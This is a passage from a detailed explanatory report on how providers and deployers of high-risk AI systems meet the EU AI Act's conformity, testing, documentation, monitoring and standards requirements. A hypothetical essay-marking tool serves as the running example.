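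If the company tested 1,600 essays and got the same average and standard deviation, the upper limit would be about 0.47 and the tool would pass. This kind of threshold gives providers a reason to test more, whereas a limit on the average alone would let a provider pass with a lucky small sample. The threshold also accounts for harms that nobody has observed yet. If the tool makes no serious errors in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be nearly 1 per cent at the same level of confidence.

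The provider chooses the metric, the limit and the level of confidence. It could choose a gap of two marks instead of half a mark, or measure the average for all pupils and overlook the recent learners. The main restriction is that the choices must suit the intended purpose. An authority could argue that a two-mark limit does not suit a tool that determines final grades, but the Act contains no number it could cite.

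"Prior defined" means that the provider must set the threshold before the test. Article 9 does not forbid the provider from loosening the threshold after a failure and testing again. The technical file must include the test logs and dated, signed reports, which may reveal that this happened. A careful provider would also date each version of its thresholds and record why it changed them.

### Why the Act contains no numbers

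As with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, one error rate would not suit every use, so Article 8 of the EU AI Act makes compliance depend on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Harmonised standards are meant to supply more detail, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

Guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, help providers decide whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on meeting the requirements, but these will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

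Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. A school can therefore compare two essay tools if their makers used similar metrics. However, the school may not learn what thresholds the makers set or how they decided that the residual risk was acceptable.

### The quality management system

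Article 17 requires the provider to have written policies, procedures and instructions that ensure compliance. They must cover thirteen subjects, including:

- design, development and testing, with the frequency of tests
- data management and the Article 9 risk management system
- changes to the AI system
- monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents
- record-keeping and communication with authorities
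- the responsibilities of managers and other staff

The essay company's procedures might require two examiners to check every new set of test essays, and might name the manager who decides what to do if they disagree. The technical file would contain the results for a particular version of the tool. Article 17 does not require someone outside the development team to make the final decision on release.

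The quality management system must be proportionate to the provider's size, without lowering the level of protection. The original Act let only microenterprises, the smallest firms, simplify how they complied with parts of Article 17. The 2026 regulation extended this to all small and medium-sized enterprises, and the Commission must issue guidelines on which parts they can simplify. A five-person company may therefore need fewer written procedures than a large one. All these enterprises must still meet Articles 9 to 15 in full, so a small company's essay tool has to be as fair as a large one's.

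### The technical file

The provider must complete the technical file before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what it must contain:

1. A general description of the system, its purpose, versions, hardware and user interface.
2. An account of how the provider built and tested it, including design choices, data, oversight measures and cybersecurity.
3. Its capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups and foreseeable unintended outcomes.
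4. An explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate.
5. A detailed description of the risk management system.
6. Relevant changes during the system's life.
7. The harmonised standards that the provider applied or, if it applied none, its own solutions.
8. A copy of the declaration of conformity.
9. The arrangements for monitoring performance after release.

The second item also covers changes the provider has already planned. If the essay company intends to retrain its tool every summer, it should describe the retraining here and explain how it will keep the tool compliant. Without this description, the company would find it harder to argue later that it had foreseen the change in the original assessment.

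Annex IV requires an explanation of the metrics but does not mention thresholds separately. Thresholds belong in the description of the risk management system, since Article 9 requires them. If the file gave only the test results, an assessor would find it hard to tell whether the provider set the thresholds before testing.

The Commission must draw up the simplified form for smaller firms' files. The original Act offered it only to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and the 2026 regulation extended it to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME category. The form may shorten the descriptions, but the provider must still have evidence that the system complies.

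### From the assessment to the market

Once the quality management system and the file are ready, the provider of an Annex III system completes the following steps:

1. It carries out the conformity assessment itself or obtains one from a notified body, depending on the system.
2. It draws up and signs the EU declaration of conformity.
3. It affixes the CE marking. A system that customers use online can have a digital marking, if they can easily find it through the interface or a machine-readable code.
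4. It registers itself and the system in the EU database.
5. It places the system on the market or puts it into service.

If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE marking. A marking without a number is therefore normal on an essay tool, and means that no outside assessor approved it. For products that also fall under other EU laws, the marking indicates that they meet those laws too.

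The database entry includes the declaration and, for most systems, the instructions for use, so parents could look up the essay tool's stated accuracy. It does not include the technical file or test reports. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally. The registration duty in Article 49 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product.

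### What the signature means

A named person signs the declaration, but Article 47 makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. The signatory at the essay company therefore needs to know whether the system meets that law as well as whether its marks are accurate.

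The provider must keep the declaration, the technical file, the quality management documents and any decisions by notified bodies for ten years after release. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for exam marking, because a pupil may not discover an error until applying to university a year later. If the logs have been deleted by then, the technical file would still show how the tool performed in tests, but perhaps not how it marked that pupil's essay.

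### What authorities can do afterwards

If the provider has reason to think its system does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also covers systems that deployers already have, by returning them to the provider or taking them out of use.

Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the training, validation and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority and ask it to organise tests.

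An authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority or the relevant product law sets a shorter deadline. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system. The measures count as justified across the Union if neither another national authority nor the Commission objects within three months.

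Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a system that has the CE marking and meets every requirement but still presents a risk. Suppose the essay tool passed its tests, but a new exam format causes it to mark dyslexic pupils unfairly. The authority can require the company to remove the risk without first proving that the original assessment was wrong.

If the CE marking, declaration, registration or technical file is missing, the authority orders the provider to correct this. If the problem persists, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system.

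### Fines

A provider that fails to meet Articles 9 to 15, skips the conformity assessment or draws up no declaration can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Giving incorrect or misleading information to a notified body or authority carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is therefore €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two figures applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 million can be fined up to €300,000. The 2026 regulation extended the lower limit to small mid-caps for this kind of breach, which reduces the maximum for a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

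These are upper limits. Authorities consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate or negligent, and how far the company cooperated. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments for the systems it supervises, for example if a company ignores an order to correct one.

An authority can justify a fine more easily for a missing declaration than for a poor judgement about residual risk. To fine a provider for poor judgement, it has to show that the judgement fell short of a requirement that sets no numerical threshold. A lenient but well-documented judgement could therefore be difficult to punish, even if the authority can still order the provider to change the system.

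### What compliance costs

The Commission published cost estimates with its original proposal in 2021, based on an average high-risk system costing about €170,000. The supplier would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and possibly another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, these costs come to €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost. The Commission also expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, depending on the use.

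These averages may be far too low for a company that has no quality management system yet. A supporting study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated separately that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it about €71,400 a year. A large company can spread this cost over many products and may already have most of the procedures. For a start-up with one essay tool, the system could cost more than the tool itself, which helps explain why the 2026 regulation simplified it for small firms.

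The estimates also predate the final text of the Act and the delays to the standards. According to the recitals to the 2026 regulation, those delays helped to make the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission concluded it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money, so one of the main benefits of compliance has no figure to compare with the costs.

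## Which EU approvals come before and after conformity assessment?

A high-risk AI system may need several checks in the EU besides the conformity assessment. A provider needs a national authority's approval before testing its system on real people, though in some countries no answer counts as approval. Some deployers must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but nobody has to approve the result. After release, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

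| When | Procedure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before conformity assessment | Testing in real-world conditions (Articles 60 and 60a) | A national authority |
| Before conformity assessment | Regulatory sandbox, which is optional (Article 57) | The provider and the authority agree on a plan |
| Before release | Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The provider or a notified body |
| Before first use | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The deployer |
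| After a substantial modification | New conformity assessment (Article 43(4)) | The provider or a notified body |
| In an emergency | Temporary authorisation (Article 46) | A market surveillance authority |

### Testing in real-world conditions

The AI Act does not normally apply to testing before release, so the essay company can run its tool on old essays in its own office without anyone's approval. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception, so the company must follow Article 60 if it wants to try the tool on this term's homework in three schools. If it meets all the article's conditions, the trial does not count as placing the tool on the market, so it can take place before the conformity assessment.

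The company must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the trial will take place. The plan covers the aims, methods, places, people and duration of the trial, and how the company will monitor it. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the authority has to approve both the plan and the trial. If it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved in countries whose law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere, the company has to wait for a decision.

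Tacit approval prevents an overworked authority from delaying a trial indefinitely, but it also allows a trial to start when no official has read the plan. Such a trial has not passed an approval gate, because nobody with authority has judged the evidence. Unread plans are probably most likely in countries that were slow to set up their authorities.

The people in the trial must give informed consent beforehand. The company must explain the purpose, the expected duration, any inconvenience and the right to refuse, and document the consent. Parents would probably decide for younger pupils. Anyone can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. The police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterwards.

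It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output, so a teacher in the trial would need to be able to replace any mark the tool gave. This is easy for homework but harder for an exam result that the school has already sent to a university.

A trial may last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months without a second approval if it notifies the authority and explains why. It must also register the trial in the EU database.

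The authority can inspect a trial without warning. If there is a serious incident or the company breaks the conditions, the authority can suspend or end the trial or require changes. It must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision. These powers partly make up for tacit approval, but only once the trial has begun.

### The extension to regulated products

Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. In 2026 the European Union extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. Other laws on testing these products still apply, so a hospital trial of a diagnostic device may need further approvals.

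A new Article 60a covers real-world testing of products in Section B, such as aircraft and machinery. Member states can choose whether to allow testing under it. Those that do must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before putting it into practice.

The provider and the authority must agree on the testing plan. Article 60a does not carry over the 30-day rule, so the authority's silence should not count as agreement. It also omits the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's output, possibly because a factory robot cannot undo a movement of its arm. The omission removes a safeguard from products that can physically injure people. The rules on consent, duration and qualified supervision still apply, and the national framework must ensure a high level of protection.

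### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where a provider can develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Sandboxes can be physical, digital or a mix of both, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, and may include real-world testing. For these tests, the authority can waive the six-month limit and the specific condition on protecting vulnerable people, but it must agree on appropriate safeguards with the provider.

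Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned, though several member states can share one. The AI Office may also set one up for the systems it supervises.

The provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan with objectives, conditions, methods and a timetable. If they find a significant risk, the provider has to reduce it adequately. The authority can suspend the testing or end the provider's participation if no effective remedy is possible. A provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act but remains liable for damage to other people.

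### What the exit report is worth

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities in the sandbox, their results and what the participants learned. If the provider asks, it also issues written proof of the activities the provider completed successfully. The provider can use both documents as evidence in the conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

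The documents do not replace the assessment. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* explains that, under the Commission's draft rules, they are only evidence of participation and learning, not a declaration of conformity. A notified body examining a face recognition system could rely on some of the sandbox's test results but would still have to decide whether the system complies.

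The essay tool needs no notified body, so the company's own assessor would be the first to use the report. An authority might look at the report later if it investigated the tool. For most Annex III systems, a sandbox, which is voluntary, may therefore be the only time before release that someone outside the company examines the system closely.

An exit report can also describe a tool's faults. If it describes how the tool marked recent learners of the language too harshly, an authority can hardly count that in the tool's favour, whatever "positively" means. The report can be published only if both the provider and the authority agree, so the public may never see it. The authorities must publish their annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of them.

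Sandboxes may also differ in quality. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may have more resources than others, and that providers might choose a less stringent sandbox. The Act could make this more tempting because participation in any national sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the Union, so an exit report from a lenient authority would formally count as much as one from a strict authority.

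Common rules could reduce this problem. The Commission collected comments on its draft until 13 January 2026 but had not yet adopted the rules when the European Parliamentary Research Service reported on them in April. The July amendments then required the rules to also cover governance, including the role of data protection authorities. In December the member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These principles are a recommendation, so they are not binding.

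### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

A conformity assessment covers a system's intended purpose, but the provider cannot know every school or benefits office that will use it. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights in their own setting. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 and applies to:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, if they use a system listed in Annex III
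- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance

The duty does not cover critical infrastructure systems or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A state school that uses the essay tool would have to do the assessment. A private school probably would too, since education is a public service. A private company that uses AI to sort job applications normally would not, although the system could affect hundreds of applicants.

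The assessment has six parts. The table shows what a school might write.

| What the deployer must describe | Possible entry for the essay tool |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The tool suggests a mark, and the teacher decides |
| The period and frequency of use | Weekly homework for one school year |
| The people and groups whom the system is likely to affect | All pupils aged 12 to 16, a third of them recent learners of the language |
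| The specific risks of harm to them | Marks that are too low, and a place in the wrong class as a result |
| Human oversight | Teachers re-mark every borderline essay |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A second teacher reviews any mark that a pupil disputes |

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. This saves work when ten schools in one town use the same tool in the same way, but a school could easily copy an assessment that does not suit it. If any of the six parts changes or becomes out of date, the deployer must update that part.

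### Notification without approval

Once the assessment is complete, the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office must develop. Article 27 does not require the authority to reply or the deployer to wait before using the system. It also does not set a level of risk at which the deployer must abandon its plans. A school could therefore record a serious risk of unfair marking, describe its complaints procedure and start using the tool the same day.

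The assessment is therefore a weak approval gate, or perhaps not one at all. It does force the deployer to think about particular groups of people before the system affects them, and it gives the authority a document to use later. The authority must evaluate the system if the results give it sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk.

Under Article 26, if a public authority finds that a system it plans to use is missing from the EU database, it may not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. However, registration provides little evidence of how well a system works.

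### How it relates to a data protection impact assessment

EU data protection law requires an impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Many deployers will need both this assessment and the one under Article 27. A school's data protection assessment might cover who can see the essays and how long the company keeps them, while its Article 27 assessment would also cover unfair marks and access to education.

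Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer has been able to include parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights impact assessment, or refer to them there. The deployer still has to cover whatever the data protection assessment leaves out.

Unlike Article 27, data protection law requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing personal data if its assessment shows a high risk that it has not reduced.

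### When a change requires a new conformity assessment

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This applies even if only the current deployer will use the modified version.

This is because the evidence concerned a different system. If the essay company replaces the language model in its tool, the old test results no longer show how accurately the tool marks essays. A new colour scheme would not matter unless it made the teachers' override button hard to see.

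Some changes are harder to classify because the definition refers to changes that "affect" compliance, which could include improvements. If the company retrains the tool on more essays by recent learners to correct its unfair marking of them, the new version may be fairer to them but less accurate for everyone else. That is a good reason to assess it again. But if every small repair required a new assessment, companies might put repairs off. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could help clarify which changes require one.

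Under internal control, the provider decides whether its own change is substantial, whereas a notified body decides this for the systems it has certified. The essay company could therefore classify a new model as a routine update without telling anyone, and an authority could challenge that classification only if it noticed the change.

### Systems that keep learning

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them at the time of the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, such a system might need a new assessment every time it learned something that affected compliance.

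Suppose the essay tool learns from teachers' corrections. The company could specify that the tool updates once a month, learns only from corrections that two teachers have confirmed, and keeps the same purpose. Before each update, the company tests the new version on 1,600 essays by recent learners. It keeps the old version in use unless the upper limit of the one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gap is below half a mark.

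In both months the standard deviation is 1.2 marks, as in the original test. In October the average gap is 0.42 marks and the upper limit about 0.47, so the company releases the update. In November the average gap is 0.46 and the upper limit about 0.51, so it does not. Neither decision requires a new conformity assessment. Raising the limit to one mark or letting the tool mark history essays would fall outside the plan, and the company would have to consider whether the change was substantial.

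A plan like this creates a series of smaller approval gates within the original one. The conformity assessment covers a range of versions, so the assessor needs to judge the limits and the monthly test as well as the first version. A statement that the tool "will improve with use" should not qualify, because it specifies no particular change.

Also, if the tool learns from its users and teachers usually accept its harsh marks, it may learn that harsh marks are correct. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk of these feedback loops.

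### How a deployer or integrator becomes the provider

Other companies and organisations can also change a system. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's obligations if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market (a contract can allocate the obligations differently)
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
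- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

If a school built its own marking service on a general-purpose chatbot that was not high-risk, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists marking schoolwork as a high-risk use. The school would then need its own technical file, quality management system and conformity assessment. The Act is less clear about a teacher who pastes a few essays into the chatbot, because it defines intended purpose by what the provider intends and does not explain how a user changes that purpose.

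The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this cooperation includes providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing and validation. The amendments also made breaching this duty punishable by a fine.

However, the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's maker had specified this, the school would have to show compliance without the maker's help. Most schools would find this nearly impossible and would do better to buy a tool that somebody else has already assessed.

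Manufacturers of products in Section A of Annex I are in a similar position. A company that sells a medical device under its own name counts as the provider of the AI safety component inside it, even if another firm developed it. The company needs a written agreement with that firm about the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply.

### How monitoring can reopen the question

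Under Article 72, providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to evaluate whether it still meets the requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, so the provider must write it before release. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. These replace a binding template that was due in February 2026.

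Deployers must also monitor the system. If a school has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when teachers follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform both the authority and the provider or distributor.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discriminatory marking could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider, or sometimes the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and, until it has informed the authorities, may not alter the system in a way that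 could hide the cause.

None of this automatically cancels the conformity assessment. If monitoring reveals a fault, the provider must correct it, and the correction may be a substantial modification that requires a new assessment. A notified body may also suspend a certificate, and an authority can order a withdrawal or recall.

The conditions in which an AI system is used can change even when the system does not. For example, a merger that brings a school many more recent learners could require a new risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001. But the merger is not a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, because the definition requires a change to the AI system. Article 43(4) therefore does not require a new conformity assessment, even though the original evidence may no longer be relevant. The provider would still have to notice the problem through monitoring and correct it, and a state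 school would have to update its fundamental rights impact assessment.

### Using a system before the assessment is complete

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can grant a temporary authorisation for reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation applies only in that authority's own country. For products in Section A of Annex I, only the exceptions in the sector's own law apply.

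Suppose a region expects severe floods and wants to use a new system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The provider asks for authorisation, and the authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. If any of them objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified.

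In urgent cases, law enforcement and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation, as long as they request it during or after use without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Discarding the results does not undo decisions already made with them, such as sending an ambulance to one house before another.

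The emergency route can involve more outside scrutiny than the normal one. A system that ranks emergency calls falls under Annex III, so its provider would ordinarily assess it alone. Under Article 46, a public authority must decide for itself whether the system complies, although it may have only a few days and an unfinished technical file.

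## Can an ISO certificate or a NIST programme count towards EU conformity?

Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a programme that follows the NIST framework gives a provider a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Only common specifications and harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal can give this presumption. In October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, became the first AI standard to qualify. A provider can still reuse much of the evidence it collected for ISO or NIST, but will have to rework some of it.

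### How a standard comes to give a presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally contained only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described how these standards are made in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission first asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies to write a standard. For AI, it chose CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The committee's experts write a draft, and anyone can comment on it in a public enquiry. The national members of CEN and CENELEC then normally hold a formal vote. Finally, the Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

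The European Commission revised its 2023 request in 2025, after the Act became law. Its *General FAQ* lists ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as non-voting observers. They explain the law but do not write the standards. For the final assessment, the Commission uses a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, for example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible.

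Citation shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If the essay company follows EN 18286 and an authority doubts its quality management, the authority has to show what is wrong. The company doesn't need a certificate to benefit from this, but an authority can check whether the company follows the standard.

Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses with articles of the Act, to show how far the presumption extends. Smith's article on the draft of EN 18286, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, identifies this as Annex ZA. EN 18286 covers only Article 17, so the company could follow it fully and still get no presumption that its tool marks essays accurately.

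### One standard cited, the others late

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard had no legal effect under the Act between those dates. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published to support the Act and part of a broader set.

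The standard on risk management is further behind. In late 2025, the quality management draft was already in public enquiry, and CEN-CENELEC expected the risk management draft to follow soon (*The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*). The risk management standard was still under development in October 2026, as were the standards on data, accuracy, human oversight and the other requirements for the system itself.

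EN 18286 took between ten months and a year to go from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft that enters public enquiry in early 2027 would be cited around December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply, so providers would have almost no time to adapt their systems.

The standards have long been late. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April 2025 that work on the standards would probably run into 2026. Smith attributes the delay partly to the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and partly to requests for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025).

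In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre, an in-house scientific service, reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by having a new drafting group complete the texts and by letting a standard skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the standard's next version. A fault pointed out in the enquiry could therefore end up in a standard with legal effect. The Commission plans to assess each draft before its enquiry, which reduces that risk except for faults that only outsiders notice.

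The Commission also proposed reforming the whole standards system in October 2026, to make it faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The reforms will probably come too late for most of the AI standards.

### Common specifications as a fallback

Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if it also expects that no suitable standard will be cited within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have already missed deadlines, so the power seems to depend mostly on how long a "reasonable period" is.

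Common specifications give the same presumption as a cited standard, but they are harder to depart from because a provider that does so must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them when it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not then planning any common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help the essay company interpret the law, but would not shift the burden of proof.

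### Should private bodies settle questions about fundamental rights?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and some of the standards they are writing concern non-discrimination and other fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to ensure that the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents are published, and that consultants name their clients.

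The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations, as Euronews (2024) reported. The campaigners argued that if standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how.

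The Commission replied that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. A questionnaire in the committee showed that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. The Commission also pays for consumer, environmental and trade union groups to take part in standards work. The consumer body ANEC, for example, receives an average of about €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards.

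The questionnaire is not very strong evidence. The Commission holds no official statistics on the committee's make-up, and the membership list omits the experts' employers. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with industry clients.

The Commission also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems and know most about them. This is a reasonable argument against excluding them, but it does not justify keeping their employees' affiliations confidential.

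The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and made several suggestions.

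More transparency would not settle who should make the value judgements. If a standard limited the average gap in marks between groups of pupils to half a mark, a private committee would have decided how much unfairness pupils must tolerate, whereas without a limit each provider would decide for itself. The Commission's checklist favours precise standards, which makes it harder to treat the committee's work as purely technical. The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard, but only after the Commission has cited it.

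### ISO/IEC 42001 is a European standard but not a harmonised one

CEN and CENELEC approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, in March 2026. Their national members had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A company in Slovenia can therefore buy it as a Slovenian standard, but its adoption gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

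The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard that counts towards EU conformity, and none of the four annexes to the European edition maps the standard's clauses to the Act. The Commission also assessed whether the standard could cover Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. It found that the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system each describes, so it requested EN 18286 instead.

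These concepts of risk can lead to different decisions. Suppose the essay company scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for the cost to itself, multiplies the two, and accepts any result below 8. Unfair marks for recent learners of the language are likely (4) but would cost the company little (1), because few schools would notice. The result is 4, so the company accepts the risk. If it scored the harm to pupils instead and gave it a 4, the result would be 16, and it would not accept the risk.

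Accepting a risk because it would cost the company little is a careless way to use ISO/IEC 42001. Assessors under the standard must also consider harm to other people, although the organisation decides how much weight to give that harm. Under the AI Act, a low cost to the company does not justify accepting harm to others.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also meant to help an organisation develop or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", taking legal obligations into account among other things, whereas the quality management system in Article 17 exists to ensure compliance with the Act. Both are systems of processes, and EN 18286 also deals with an organisation, so the Commission did not reject ISO/IEC 42001 merely on that ground.

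An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's processes, whereas Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for the AI system itself. Even if the company excludes ISO controls that it considers unnecessary, it must still meet the Act's requirements for human oversight and accuracy.

A certificate may still have some value in a dispute. Under Article 99, authorities setting a fine must consider the technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A working management system could count in the company's favour, though the company would still have to correct the tool.

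### What NIST's crosswalks can and cannot do

A crosswalk is a table that matches parts of one document with similar parts of another. NIST published one with its framework in January 2023, comparing the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, with the AI Act and several other documents. The Act was still a draft then and has since changed, so the table is of little use for checking compliance today.

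NIST's online resource centre also has a crosswalk that matches the framework's subcategories with the clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001. This could help the essay company if it already follows the framework and now wants a certificate. The crosswalk would not bring the company closer to a presumption of conformity, since neither document gives one.

The annex in a harmonised standard shows which legal requirements the standard covers, and the Commission has assessed the standard against them. A crosswalk also has rows of matching provisions, but a match may mean only that two documents are about the same subject. For instance, the NIST framework and Article 9 both deal with residual risk, but only Article 9 requires the provider to reduce it through design first.

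The NIST framework could not gain a presumption of conformity by itself. It would first have to become the basis of a European standard that the Commission requested and cited, or of a common specification.

### Which evidence a provider can reuse

Providers can reuse existing documents when they prepare their file for the AI Act. If the essay company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows the NIST framework, it already has many of the documents it needs. It should check each one against the Act itself rather than against a crosswalk.

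| Existing document | What the company can reuse | What it has to add or redo |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Results for the same version and intended purpose | Proof that it set suitable thresholds before testing, and tests of any groups it left out |
| ISO impact assessment | The analysis of affected groups and foreseeable misuse | Measures against each hazard and a judgement of the remaining risk |
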